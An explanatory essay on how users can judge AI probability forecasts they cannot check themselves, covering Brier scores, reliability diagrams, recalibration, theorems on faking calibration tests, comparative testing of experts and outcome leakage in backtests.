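# Trust in AI forecasts that users cannot verify themselves

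## Why a user often cannot check a forecast

AI forecasting systems estimate the probability of future events, such as a candidate winning an election or a regulator approving a drug. Most consist of a large language model (the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude) and software that makes it search for information, follow long instructions and combine several lines of research into one probability. Companies now sell these forecasts. The buyers usually had no part in making them and could not produce their own for comparison, so they need some other reason to believe them.

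Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a test that the blogger Scott Alexander ran in July 2026 on a forecasting system made by the company FutureSearch. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had recently started Intercept, a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. Alexander asked the system how likely it was that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040, so nobody can score its answer for 14 years. The system took five minutes and charged $8 to return a probability of 7%, with 212 cited sources and a summary of its reasons. These were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, Intercept's own roadmap puts products at least five to seven years away, people may not bother with regular nasal sprays against a mild illness, and the US does not routinely count colds across its population.

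### What a probability claims

A probability forecast is an estimate of how likely an event is, from 0% to 100%. The forecast question resolves when its answer is known and people can score the forecast against it. A question can resolve only if its wording makes clear what counts. For example, "halving colds" could mean half as many colds or half as many people catching one in a given year.

A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. If a system gives a 7% chance that colds will halve by 2040 and they do, the forecast may still have been right, because events with a 7% chance should happen about one time in 14. If colds do not halve, that result is only about 1.3 times as likely under a 7% forecast as under a 30% forecast (0.93 against 0.70), so it barely helps a user tell which forecast was better.

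So it is better to judge forecasters over many forecasts, and the usual measure is the Brier score. This is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower is better. A forecast of 7% scores 0.07² = 0.0049 if the event does not happen and 0.93² = 0.8649 if it does. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

If an event's real chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from the randomness of the event, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong number. It is zero only when q equals p, so the score rewards honesty. However, a single question gives little evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. If the real chance of halving colds is 14% rather than the stated 7%, the expected penalty for the error is 0.0049, but the score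 will be either 0.0049 or 0.8649, depending on the outcome. It takes a hundred or more such questions to distinguish an error of this size from luck.

A user needs to compare a forecaster's score with another score on the same questions, because scores depend on how hard the questions were. *Making Algorithms Trustworthy*, a lecture by the statistician David Spiegelhalter (2018), compares algorithms that predict which passengers survived the Titanic. Giving every passenger the same 39% chance of survival scored 0.232, where lower is better, and a simple decision tree scored 0.139. A more elaborate tree, over-fitted to its training data, classified the same share of passengers correctly as the simple tree (80.6%) but scored 0.150 because its probabilities were worse. A seller who advertised only the share of correct answers would hide that difference.

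### Three obstacles

Often the outcome comes too late. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) imagines the claim that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. A layperson in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone outside in Santa Fe that day will know. The delay does little harm if the forecast is about next month's election. But a donor deciding whether to support Intercept has to decide now, and by 2040 the system that gave the 7% forecast will almost certainly be long out of use.

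Other forecasts concern a single case. Alexander imagines a system that reads a couple's messages and gives them an 85% chance of divorce within five years. The couple will eventually learn whether the marriage lasted, but one outcome is almost no evidence of whether 85% was the right number. A developer who had made thousands of such forecasts could find out how many of those couples divorced, but this couple could not unless the developer published the results and they had reason to believe them.

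Some forecasts concern outcomes that nobody will ever observe. The FutureSearch system listed this among its reasons for a low probability. There is no national surveillance of colds, and the pandemic distorts the figures for 2020 to 2026, so a real halving might be impossible to demonstrate. Forecasts that compare choices have a similar problem. A party that asks which of two candidates would be more likely to win can nominate only one, so it can never check the forecast for the other. Alexander thinks the freedom to ask such questions is an advantage of AI forecasters over prediction markets, which need a rule for paying out. After he sent FutureSearch a draft, the company added a feature for forecasting explicitly causal conditionals. This may well be useful, but customers can now buy forecasts that they will never be able to check against an outcome. Acting on a forecast can also undermine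 the check, as when donors read a forecast of 7%, keep their money, and so make failure more likely.

### Claims by a system and claims about it

A user who cannot check the outcome has to rely on other evidence. *Should We Trust Algorithms?* (Spiegelhalter, 2020) distinguishes the trustworthiness of claims made by an algorithm from that of claims made about it. The 7% is a claim by the system. Alexander heard a claim about a system at a prediction-market conference, where a startup founder said his own AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting exchange Kalshi. Account records could settle that claim because it concerns the past.

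Most reasons for trusting an uncheckable forecast therefore begin as claims about the system, and a user still needs a reason to think they apply to the particular forecast. Spiegelhalter recommends that users ask, among other things, whether the present case lies within the system's competence. For example, a system that made money on Kalshi may or may not be good at forecasting epidemiology fourteen years ahead.

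A system can also improve results even if its forecasts are often wrong. Spiegelhalter proposes testing algorithms in four phases modelled on drug trials: performance on test cases, comparison with human judgement, controlled trials of the effect in the field, and monitoring in routine use. He describes an older trial in which 40 junior emergency doctors diagnosed acute abdominal pain over 29 months, some of them with the help of a computer program. The program was right 64% of the time, and less than half the time when it diagnosed appendicitis. Yet among patients with non-specific pain, admissions and surgery fell by more than 45%. He attributes this to the forms and the computer together encouraging doctors to commit to a diagnosis. The hospitals could truthfully have said that the program helped, even though a patient would have had little reason to believe its diagnosis of appendicitis.

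Users' trust in a forecasting system can grow without the system or the people behind it becoming more trustworthy, and the reverse is also true. Alexander expects people who dismiss "an 11% chance" from a human as fake precision to accept it from a machine, because science fiction has taught them that machines think that way. If he is right, trust will rise with no change in trustworthiness. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, on whom Spiegelhalter draws, argues that organisations should aim to demonstrate trustworthiness, not to increase trust. In her view disclosure alone does not achieve this, since people must also be able to reach the information, understand it, use it and assess it. The 212 sources behind the 7% are easy to reach but hard to assess, because reading each one for ten minutes would take about 35 hours.

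### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In his paper, Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, when the novice has no opinions in the field firm enough to judge the experts by. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of them, evidence of their interests and biases, and their track records. He was writing about human experts, and some of these kinds of evidence apply to software better than others.

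Arguments can help a novice directly, by giving premises and an inference that the novice can follow. Goldman thinks this is rare, because most of the premises are claims within the field. Arguments can also help indirectly. If an expert answers all her opponent's objections and the opponent doesn't answer hers, the novice may infer that she knows more. Quick, smooth replies from a person are weak evidence of expertise, since well-coached witnesses give them too. From a language model they are almost no evidence, because the model writes fluently whether or not it is right. A user can look up how many viruses cause colds, but cannot check the step from four good reasons for pessimism to a forecast of 7% rather than 3% or 15%.

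Agreement counts only so far as the second expert could have disagreed. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. Let X and Y be experts who both believe a hypothesis H. Learning that X believes H should multiply the novice's odds on H by the ratio of two probabilities: that X would believe H if it were true, and that X would believe it if it were false. Learning that Y agrees multiplies the odds again, by

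P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

If Y is a disciple who follows X whether or not H is true, this second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. Suppose a novice starts at even odds and an expert's word multiplies those odds by 4. One expert brings the novice to 80%. A second expert who is equally good and, given the truth about H, independent of the first brings the novice to 94%, while a disciple leaves the figure at 80%. This problem is worse with software than with people, because forecasting systems are usually adaptations of a few leading language models and can read the same web pages. When another company's system gives nearly the same answer on colds, the user cannot tell how much weight to give the agreement.

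Credentials are one form of appraisal by other experts, and the counterpart for software is a tournament placing or an independent test. Unlike a doctor's degree, which stays with the person who earned it, a test result may describe a model that the developer has since replaced under the same product name. Goldman allows an inference from proven experts to the students they trained. A similar inference from a tested version to its successor would require evidence that the changes did not make the forecasts worse.

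Evidence about an expert's interests can also help a user judge the developer of a forecasting system, if not the program itself. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Developers of forecasting systems also decide which results to publish. Alexander argues that AI forecasters, unlike traders on a prediction market, are not after the user's money. That is fair for the program, but some of the companies trade on their own forecasts, and a user would want to know whether the company held a position on the question. Goldman worries more about a bias common to a whole field, because the other experts then share it. He was thinking of research communities, but the same concern would apply to language models that learned from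 much the same text.

Goldman says track records may be the novice's best evidence. The novice does not need to understand the field, only to see that someone repeatedly made claims that laypeople could not judge at the time and that later turned out true. Track records also suit software better than the other kinds of evidence do. A program can answer thousands of questions, which no human expert will do. But Goldman's favourite examples are feats with countless possible wrong answers, where lucky guesses hardly ever succeed, like choosing the one medicine that works from tens of thousands or landing a spacecraft on the moon. Most forecasting questions allow only yes or no, so each success proves much less, and a record must be long to prove much. A spectacular profit has the further weakness that the many people whose systems lost money do not publicize their losses.

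### Reliability without understanding

None of the five kinds of evidence requires the user to know how the system works. Process reliabilism, a theory Goldman proposed in 1979, explains why that might be acceptable. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply this to computer simulations, which philosophers call epistemically opaque because they run through far more steps than any person could survey. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable. They borrow Goldman's comparison with an espresso machine, in which a good cup from a reliable machine makes the next cup more likely to be good, but a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. Durán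 (2023) extends the view to machine learning in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*.

The definition needs adjusting for forecasts, since no outcome makes 7% true or false. The natural substitute is a process whose probabilities match how often things happen and that distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones. If FutureSearch's system does this for questions about medicine in the 2040s, then on this view Alexander may reasonably believe the 7% without reading any of the 212 sources.

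A user who trusts a forecast because it comes from a reliable system needs to know that the system is reliable, and an unreliable system can show the same number on the screen. Durán and Formanek accept part of this objection. Traditional reliabilism does not ask the believer to justify the process, but they do. They name four sources of justification: verification and validation, robustness analysis (checking whether different models give the same result), a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They admit that they cannot say where the chain of justifications ends. Validation means comparing results with measurements, so a forecast cannot be validated until its question resolves. Forecasts for 2040 are in much the same position as climate science, where, they note, data are so scarce that justification comes largely from expert knowledge. Elsewhere they call expert knowledge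 a rather weak source when it stands alone.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys has objected that a few egregious errors, however rare, can destroy a system's claim to reliability. Durán defends reliabilism against him in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025). The objection has some force for forecasting. A system that gives 1% to a disaster that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.98 on that question, which adds only about 0.001 to its average across a thousand questions. A good average is therefore little reassurance to a user who relied on that one forecast.

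*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) takes the objection about knowing further. It argues that users cannot step outside their own position to see whether a process is in fact reliable, so they need reasons they can give themselves and others. Schmidt and Blatt add that reliability depends on who reads the output. Their example is a rescue robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". An engineer who knows the system's limits treats the label with caution, while a novice takes it as beyond doubt, so the same program can be part of a reliable process for the engineer and an unreliable one for the novice. Similarly, one reader of a 7% forecast will plan for a one-in-14 chance, and another will assume the event won't happen. Schmidt and Blatt also hold that how reliable a process needs to be depends on what happens if the belief is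 wrong.

The proposed remedy is certification by institutions that examine a system on behalf of people who cannot. These institutions would have access to the system's main design choices and the problems its developers foresaw, and would themselves be under public scrutiny. This seems right for the robot, because a certifier can send it through as many doors as needed. A certifier of fourteen-year forecasts could inspect the design and the short-term record, but could not check the forecasts themselves until 2040.

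## What a calibration report shows and what it hides

Developers often sum up a system's short-term record in a calibration report, which compares its stated probabilities with how often the events happened. If the system is well calibrated, events it put at 70% happened about 70% of the time. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes an example of terrible calibration from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied pundits' forecasts from 1985 to 2005. Optimists gave rosy ten-year scenarios a 65% chance, and 15% came true, while pessimists gave bleak ones a 70% chance, and 12% came true.

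### Drawing a reliability diagram

Calibration reports usually show a reliability diagram. Resolved forecasts are grouped by stated probability, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and each group is plotted as a point, with its average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. If the system is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. A point below the diagonal means that events happened less often than forecast. Foster's *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (1999) instead plots each of ten groups at its midpoint, which is simpler but would put a group containing only 1% forecasts at 5%.

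Each point also needs an error bar. If a group has n forecasts and each event has probability p, the share that happens has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of the time it falls within two standard errors of p. With 20 forecasts of 70%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so 10 to 18 of those events could easily happen even if the system is perfectly calibrated. A point at 55% would look bad on the diagram but be weak evidence of a fault.

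Groups this small are common. *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), from the forecasting website Metaculus, describes a tournament for forecasting programs, called bots. The tournament scored 297 questions, and about 56% of its questions were yes-or-no. A bot that answered all of the yes-or-no questions would have around 165 forecasts for its diagram, or 16 to 17 per group if they were spread evenly. A team of professional human forecasters answered only 63 of the yes-or-no questions, or about six per group.

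Overall scores on so few questions are noisy too. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* examines human forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. Critics had described the forecasts' Brier score of 0.207 as near chance. In simulations of the outcomes that assumed the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, the score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The data therefore could not show whether the forecasters were well or badly calibrated.

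A good diagram also shows how often the system used each probability. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) does this with a small histogram inside each diagram, drawn from forecasts on 965 questions. Without the histogram, a reader might not notice that nearly all of a system's forecasts were close to 30%.

### Calibrated but uninformative

That matters because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. The Brier score splits into three parts:

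Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) credits this split to Murphy in 1973. Suppose there are N forecasts in all, and that group k contains n_k of them, each stating the probability f_k. Let o_k be the share of events in that group that happened, and o the share that happened overall (the base rate). Then

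- calibration error = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − o_k)²
- discrimination = Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − o)²
- base-rate uncertainty = o(1 − o).

Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. Discrimination measures how far each group's observed frequency is from the base rate, so it is large when the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the events, so no forecaster can change it. The split is exact if all forecasts in a group state the same probability.

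Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. Forecaster A says 30% every day. Forecaster B says 10% on 60 days, 6 of them wet, and 60% on the other 40, 24 of them wet. Forecaster C sorts the days into the same two groups as B but says 30% where B says 10%, and 90% where B says 60%. Base-rate uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for all three.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
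| A: always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B: 10% or 60% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| C: 30% or 90% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

A and B both have perfect reliability diagrams, but only B's forecasts show which days are likely to be wet. C's diagram looks terrible, and C's Brier score is no better than A's. Yet C's forecasts contain as much information about the weather as B's, and anyone who has noticed the pattern in C's errors can convert C's forecasts into B's, which nobody can do with A's. Foster and Hart (2023) conclude in *Calibeating* that it is better to test experts by the Brier score than by calibration alone, because expertise lies in sorting days into groups with similar outcomes.

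Calibration still helps people who act on forecasts. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) consider someone who always chooses the action that would be best if the forecast were right. They prove that if the forecasts are calibrated and the costs and benefits are bounded, no other rule for turning those forecasts into actions would have done noticeably better in the long run. An organiser who cancels outdoor events when the chance of rain exceeds 50% will never cancel on A's advice, and if A's forecasts are all she has, that is the right policy. With B's forecasts she would cancel on 40 days, 24 of them wet. Foster and Hart also show that the ranking of two calibrated forecasters can depend on which scoring rule is used. Every decision has its own scoring rule, so the better of two informative systems for one user may be the worse for another.

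A poor system can pass a calibration check by always forecasting the base rate. A developer who also writes the test questions can set the base rate instead of having to estimate it. Suppose half the questions ask whether various events will happen and the other half ask whether the same events will fail to happen. Exactly half will resolve yes, so a system that always forecasts 50% will be perfectly calibrated.

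### How many forecasts it takes

The formula for the error bars also shows how many forecasts a user needs to catch an error of a given size. If the system says p, and the user wants to notice when the real frequency differs from p by d, then d should be at least two standard errors. Setting 2√(p(1 − p)/n) equal to d gives

n ≈ 4p(1 − p)/d².

Telling a true rate of 70% from one of 60% takes 4 × 0.7 × 0.3/0.1² = 84 resolved forecasts. Telling 1% from 2% takes 396, and if the true rate is 1%, only about four of the 396 forecast events will happen. The difference between 1% and 2% matters to anyone using forecasts to insure against disasters, because the fair premium at 2% is twice the premium at 1%.

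These numbers are for a single group of forecasts, not a whole report, and they are on the low side. If a system's 70% forecasts come true 60% of the time, a user with 84 of them will miss the error about half the time. She needs about 170 to have an 80% chance of catching it. To have the same chance of detecting that 1% forecasts come true 2% of the time, she needs about 980. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Fifty forecasts about seats in the same election may all be wrong for the same reason, in which case they provide much less evidence than fifty independent forecasts.

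### Errors that cancel out

A calibration report can hide errors that cancel out, even when the sample is large. Suppose a system assigns a 70% probability to each of 50 political events and 50 medical events, and 45 of the political events happen but only 25 of the medical ones. Overall, 70 of the 100 events happened, so the system appears perfectly calibrated at 70%. But a user with a medical question should read this system's 70% as 50%. Errors over different time horizons can cancel in the same way, for instance if a system is too cautious about next week and too confident about next year.

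Checking calibration within groups of forecasts reveals a mistake only if the groups line up with the pattern the forecaster missed. Foster and Vohra give the example of weather that repeats the sequence dry, dry, wet, wet, with a forecaster who says 50% every day. The forecasts are calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days. Yet it always rains after two dry days, so anyone who checked only the days that follow two dry ones would find that the forecaster said 50% and it rained every time.

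A report by subject, horizon and probability range would let a user look up how the system has done on questions like hers, but it would need a lot of data. Five subjects, three horizons and ten probability ranges make 150 cells, and at 84 forecasts per cell the developer would need 12,600 resolved forecasts. Cells for horizons of a decade or more will be empty, because no language model has been forecasting for that long. Some cells will also look good or bad by luck. Even a perfectly calibrated system would have about seven of the 150 outside their 95% error bars, and a seller could advertise only the cells that came out well. To avoid this suspicion, a developer should choose the cells before seeing the results and publish all of them.

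### Recalibration

Many developers adjust their system's probabilities before publishing them. A common method is Platt scaling, also called logistic recalibration, which replaces a stated probability p with

q = σ(a · logit(p) + b).

Here logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, and σ turns the result back into a probability. The method raises the odds to the power a and then multiplies them by e^b. If a is below 1, forecasts move towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, a forecast of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1). If a is above 1, forecasts move away from 50%. Changing b moves all the forecasts up or down, which helps if the system tends to give "yes" too high a probability. The developer chooses a and b to fit past forecasts whose outcomes are known. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) does this by minimising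 log loss, a score based on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened.

Platt scaling fitted to forecaster C's hundred days gives a ≈ 0.85 and b ≈ −1.47. This changes C's 30% forecasts to 10% and its 90% forecasts to 60%, which makes them the same as B's and lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.15. Platt scaling cannot improve forecaster A's forecasts, because it maps equal forecasts to equal forecasts.

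In *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a May 2026 review of Metaculus' research, Ben Wilson of Metaculus reports that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. The forecasts came from two tournaments in the first half of 2025, which together had about 440 yes-or-no questions, according to Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* and its report on the following quarter. Because the Brier score squares calibration error, a small improvement can reflect a much larger error in the probabilities. If all of the 0.016 gain came from better calibration, the bots' probabilities had been off by about 13 percentage points.

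*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) shows that such an adjustment can improve calibration without improving discrimination. It tested the older models Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, and found an average gap of 10 to 12 percentage points between stated probability and observed frequency, compared with 5.5 points for humans. Platt scaling reduced Claude's gap to 3.4 points, which is better than the human baseline. Yet its Brier score, where lower is better, improved only from 0.146 to 0.129, while the humans scored 0.061. The difference was in discrimination, measured by AUC, the chance that an event that happened received a higher probability than one that did not. Claude's AUC stayed at 0.723, against 0.958 for the humans. A company selling this system could truthfully say that it was better calibrated than people, although its Brier score was twice as bad.

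Recalibration can help more when a system starts out worse. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of four models with no special training for the task by 0.077 to 0.102, but improved those of three specially trained models by at most 0.007. Claude Opus 5, a much newer model and one of the four without special training, scored 0.200 after the adjustment, so its original probabilities must have scored about 0.28 or worse, worse than always saying 50%. The model was fairly good at telling the cases apart, but its original probabilities would have misled a user who took them at face value.

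The adjustment has to suit the system. Language models have a reputation for hedging towards 50%, so some developers fix a at √3, which turns 70% into 81%. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tried this on averaged forecasts from several runs and made the Brier score slightly worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Peker and Wilkening (2024), in *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs*, find that pushing combined forecasts away from 50% improves calibration in many settings but may cause problems in others.

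A single a and b also cannot correct errors that cancel out across groups of questions. In the example of politics and medicine, 70% is right on average, so a fit to all the questions would leave it unchanged. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* therefore tries a separate b for each of the nine sources of questions in ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) recalibrates outside forecasts separately for different groups of questions, but pulls each group's a and b towards the overall values if the group has few outcomes. The fit to a group with n outcomes gets a weight of n/(n + 50), which is one sixth for 10 outcomes and half for 50. This seems a sensible compromise, though a group with no outcomes just gets the correction fitted to the other groups.

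A seller can also produce a perfect calibration diagram by recalibrating forecasts after the outcomes are known. Foster and Hart point out that if it rained on 40% of the days when a forecaster said 70%, replacing every 70% with 40% brings the calibration error to zero. This works for any forecaster, so a perfect diagram means little if the developer fitted the correction to the same forecasts that appear in it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* avoids this direct overlap by testing each forecast with a correction fitted to the others, but some of the others may concern the same question at a different date, so the paper warns that its estimates may be optimistic. A user should ask whether the developer fixed the correction before the questions in the diagram resolved.

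Foster and Hart recalibrate a forecaster's chances of rain as the outcomes come in. They replace each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days when the forecaster said the same thing. They prove that in the long run this lowers the Brier score by at least the original forecaster's calibration error, for any sequence of rainy and dry days. Anyone with access to past outcomes can therefore add good calibration to someone else's forecasts.

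### Calibration without any knowledge

Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather, and has no existing forecasts to start from, can make forecasts that are almost certain to be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of wet and dry days. This is true even if an adversary who knows the forecaster's method picks the weather.

The forecaster has to randomise, because otherwise the adversary could work out each forecast in advance and make it rain exactly when the forecast was below 50%. It would then rain on every day with a forecast of 40% and on no day with a forecast of 60%. When the forecaster picks at random between several numbers, the adversary has to choose the weather without knowing which number the forecaster will pick.

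A forecaster can reduce his average calibration error using only a list of past forecasts and outcomes, by hedging between neighbouring numbers. Suppose he has said 40% and 50% equally often, and it rained on 45% of the days in each case, so 40% has been too low and 50% too high. Today he tosses a coin to choose between them. If it rains, he is equally likely to worsen the error at 40% or reduce the error at 50%. If it stays dry, he is equally likely to reduce the error at 40% or worsen the error at 50%. On average, the total error hardly grows while the number of days keeps rising, so the average error shrinks. Unless some number is already exactly right, there is always such a pair, because a forecast of 0% can never have been too high and a forecast of 100% can never have been too low.

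*Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) reports that randomising methods can make calibration error fall in proportion to 1/√T after T forecasts, and that in general none can guarantee a faster rate. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many forecasts. These methods also need outcomes as they go along, so they would be no use to a system that had to answer a thousand questions before any of them resolved, though always stating the base rate might still work there.

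Dividing up the forecasts does not close the loophole in principle either. Foster and Vohra describe a later result by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra, in which the tester checks calibration on many subsets of days, such as even-numbered days or days following two dry ones. For any countable list of such checks, which can include every rule a computer could apply, some randomising method passes them all in the long run.

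### Sandroni's theorem

Perhaps calibration is just a bad test, and a cleverer one would expose the ignorant forecaster. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that this hope fails for a very broad class of tests. His theorem covers any test with these properties:

- It gives a verdict after a finite number of forecasts.
- It looks only at the forecasts and the outcomes.
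- It very probably passes an expert who knows the real probabilities, whatever those are.

For any such test, a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about what he is forecasting can use a randomising method that passes with the same high probability on every possible sequence of outcomes.

The proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and an opponent called Nature, who chooses the outcomes. If Nature had to announce its plan first, including any dice it would roll, the forecaster could calculate the true probability of rain each day and state it. He would then pass the test, which is assumed to pass any forecaster who knows the true probabilities. The minimax theorem, a classic result in game theory, implies that a player who may randomise in such a game can guarantee as much without hearing the opponent's plan as he could after hearing it. So a single randomised method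 must pass against every plan Nature might have, and therefore on every sequence of outcomes.

False experts are hard to catch largely because the test must pass every true expert. Suppose a test lasts one day, the forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain, and it rains. The tester cannot fail him, because an expert who knew that the real chance was 50% would have given the same forecast. Over many days the tester has more evidence, but she still has to allow for any pattern of probabilities, however strange. Keeping the test secret does not help. Foster and Vohra note that the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known tests, and if each of those passes true experts, so does the mixture.

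The Brier score only partly solves the problem the theorem raises. A forecaster who uses the hedging method will usually discriminate poorly and so score poorly, but the tester has to know what a good score would be. In the rain example, B's 0.15 beats A's 0.21, but the real probabilities may have been 0% and 100%, in which case someone who knew them would have scored 0. Without another forecaster to compare, the tester cannot tell whether a better score was possible.

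Later work tried to avoid the impossibility result by relaxing its assumptions. Stewart shows that testing is generally possible if the tester has prior beliefs about how the outcomes arise and accepts a small chance, by those beliefs, of failing a true expert. This fits how people usually judge forecasters, since nobody seriously considers every possible pattern of weather. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot rely on passing, but it needs the whole forecasting method, including what the forecaster would have said if events had gone differently. It would be odd to ask a person for this, but a tester could in principle run forecasting software on invented histories. However, Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, point out that tests of this kind are computationally infeasible, some of them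 because they rest on the axiom of choice. Shmaya proves that if the tester sees only the forecasts actually made, the impossibility extends to practically any test that mathematicians can define, even one that runs forever.

### Testing two experts against each other

The more practical reply is to test two forecasters at once. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008) shows that if one of two experts knows the real probabilities, a simple test can identify which one. The tester needs no prior knowledge and can reach any desired degree of certainty in a fixed amount of time.

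Foster and Vohra's survey notes that the test amounts to a likelihood ratio, which is the product of the probabilities one expert gave to what actually happened, divided by the same product for the other expert. Over the hundred days of the rain example, B's forecasts make the actual weather about 2.3 million times as likely as A's do. A calibration check cannot tell the two experts apart. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) gets a similar result by checking whether each expert is calibrated given what the others said. A fails because it rained on 60% of the days when B said 60% and A said 30%. B passes because A's constant 30% gives no reason to change any of B's forecasts.

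In the game against Nature, a forecaster who doesn't know which of two kinds of weather Nature picked can hedge by stating the average probability, because a random choice between the two is just another kind of weather. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain that this stops working if a second expert knows which kind Nature picked. The ignorant forecaster's average is then compared with the informed expert's sharper probabilities for the same days.

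The result holds only if one expert knows the truth and the ignorant one cannot see that expert's forecasts. In practice, no forecaster of elections or epidemics knows the truth. Foster and Vohra report a proof by Olszewski and Sandroni that two ignorant forecasters can both pass a test meant to identify the one who knows, even without coordinating. Winning a comparison shows only that a system is better than its rival, so the choice of rival matters. An ignorant forecaster who can see the other's forecasts can copy them, which is why Metaculus hid its professionals' forecasts from the bots. A developer who compares a system with public betting odds should say whether the system could see the odds.

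### Limits on computing power

The other reply is that the ignorant forecaster may need an impractical amount of computing power. Fortnow and Vohra (2009) show this with a test that reads the sequence of wet and dry days as a large number followed by its possible prime factors. A forecaster fails only if the factors are correct and he gave them a very low probability. A true expert hardly ever fails, because outcomes she rightly considers very unlikely hardly ever happen. But to pass on every sequence, an ignorant forecaster would have to give a reasonable probability to the correct factors of any number. Anyone could then use his forecasts to factor large numbers. No known method for ordinary computers can do this quickly, and much encryption depends on that difficulty.

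Nobody can efficiently fake every test unless factoring is easy. This gives little reassurance to someone reading a reliability diagram, because real weather does not encode prime factors and the hedging method that fakes calibration needs hardly any computing power. The result is more useful for deciding which tests to trust. Fortnow and Vohra prove that for any limit on a forecaster's computing time, there is a slightly more demanding test that no ignorant forecaster within the limit can be sure of passing. Foster and Vohra conclude in their survey that a user should be sceptical when a very complicated forecaster passes a very simple test. This advice applies to large language models, which are among the most complicated forecasters, when their calibration is tested only by sorting their answers into ten groups.

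## Track records from backtests and live tournaments

To compare a forecasting system with a rival, a user needs a long record of both answering the same questions. Developers can build this record through live tests or backtests. In a live test, the system forecasts events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so scoring has to wait until the outcomes are known. In a backtest, the developer gives the system only information from before a chosen past date and asks about later events whose outcomes are now known. A backtest gives results immediately, and the developer can repeat it with every new version of the system.

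A backtest result is evidence of forecasting skill only if the system doesn't know the outcomes. Information about them can leak in through the model's training, search results and the choice of questions.

### What the model remembers

A language model learns from text written up to some date, its training cutoff. If that text runs to late 2024, it probably includes the result of that year's US election, so asking the model to forecast the election mostly tests its memory. Some developers try to avoid this problem by telling the model to ignore everything after a chosen date.

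*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023. About 200 of the questions had resolved before any of the models' training cutoffs, and the rest resolved after all of them. Without the instruction, the models did much better on the earlier questions. The instruction closed 48% of that gap overall. It closed 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the press covers elections and wars so heavily. Fewer than 2% of the models' written explanations referred to later events, so reading them would not have exposed the problem.

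To check whether the earlier questions were just easier, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek's Brier score was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204, although the two did about equally well on later questions. This is good evidence of leakage, but DeepSeek's training data also included more of the news leading up to those events, so memory of the outcomes may not explain the whole difference.

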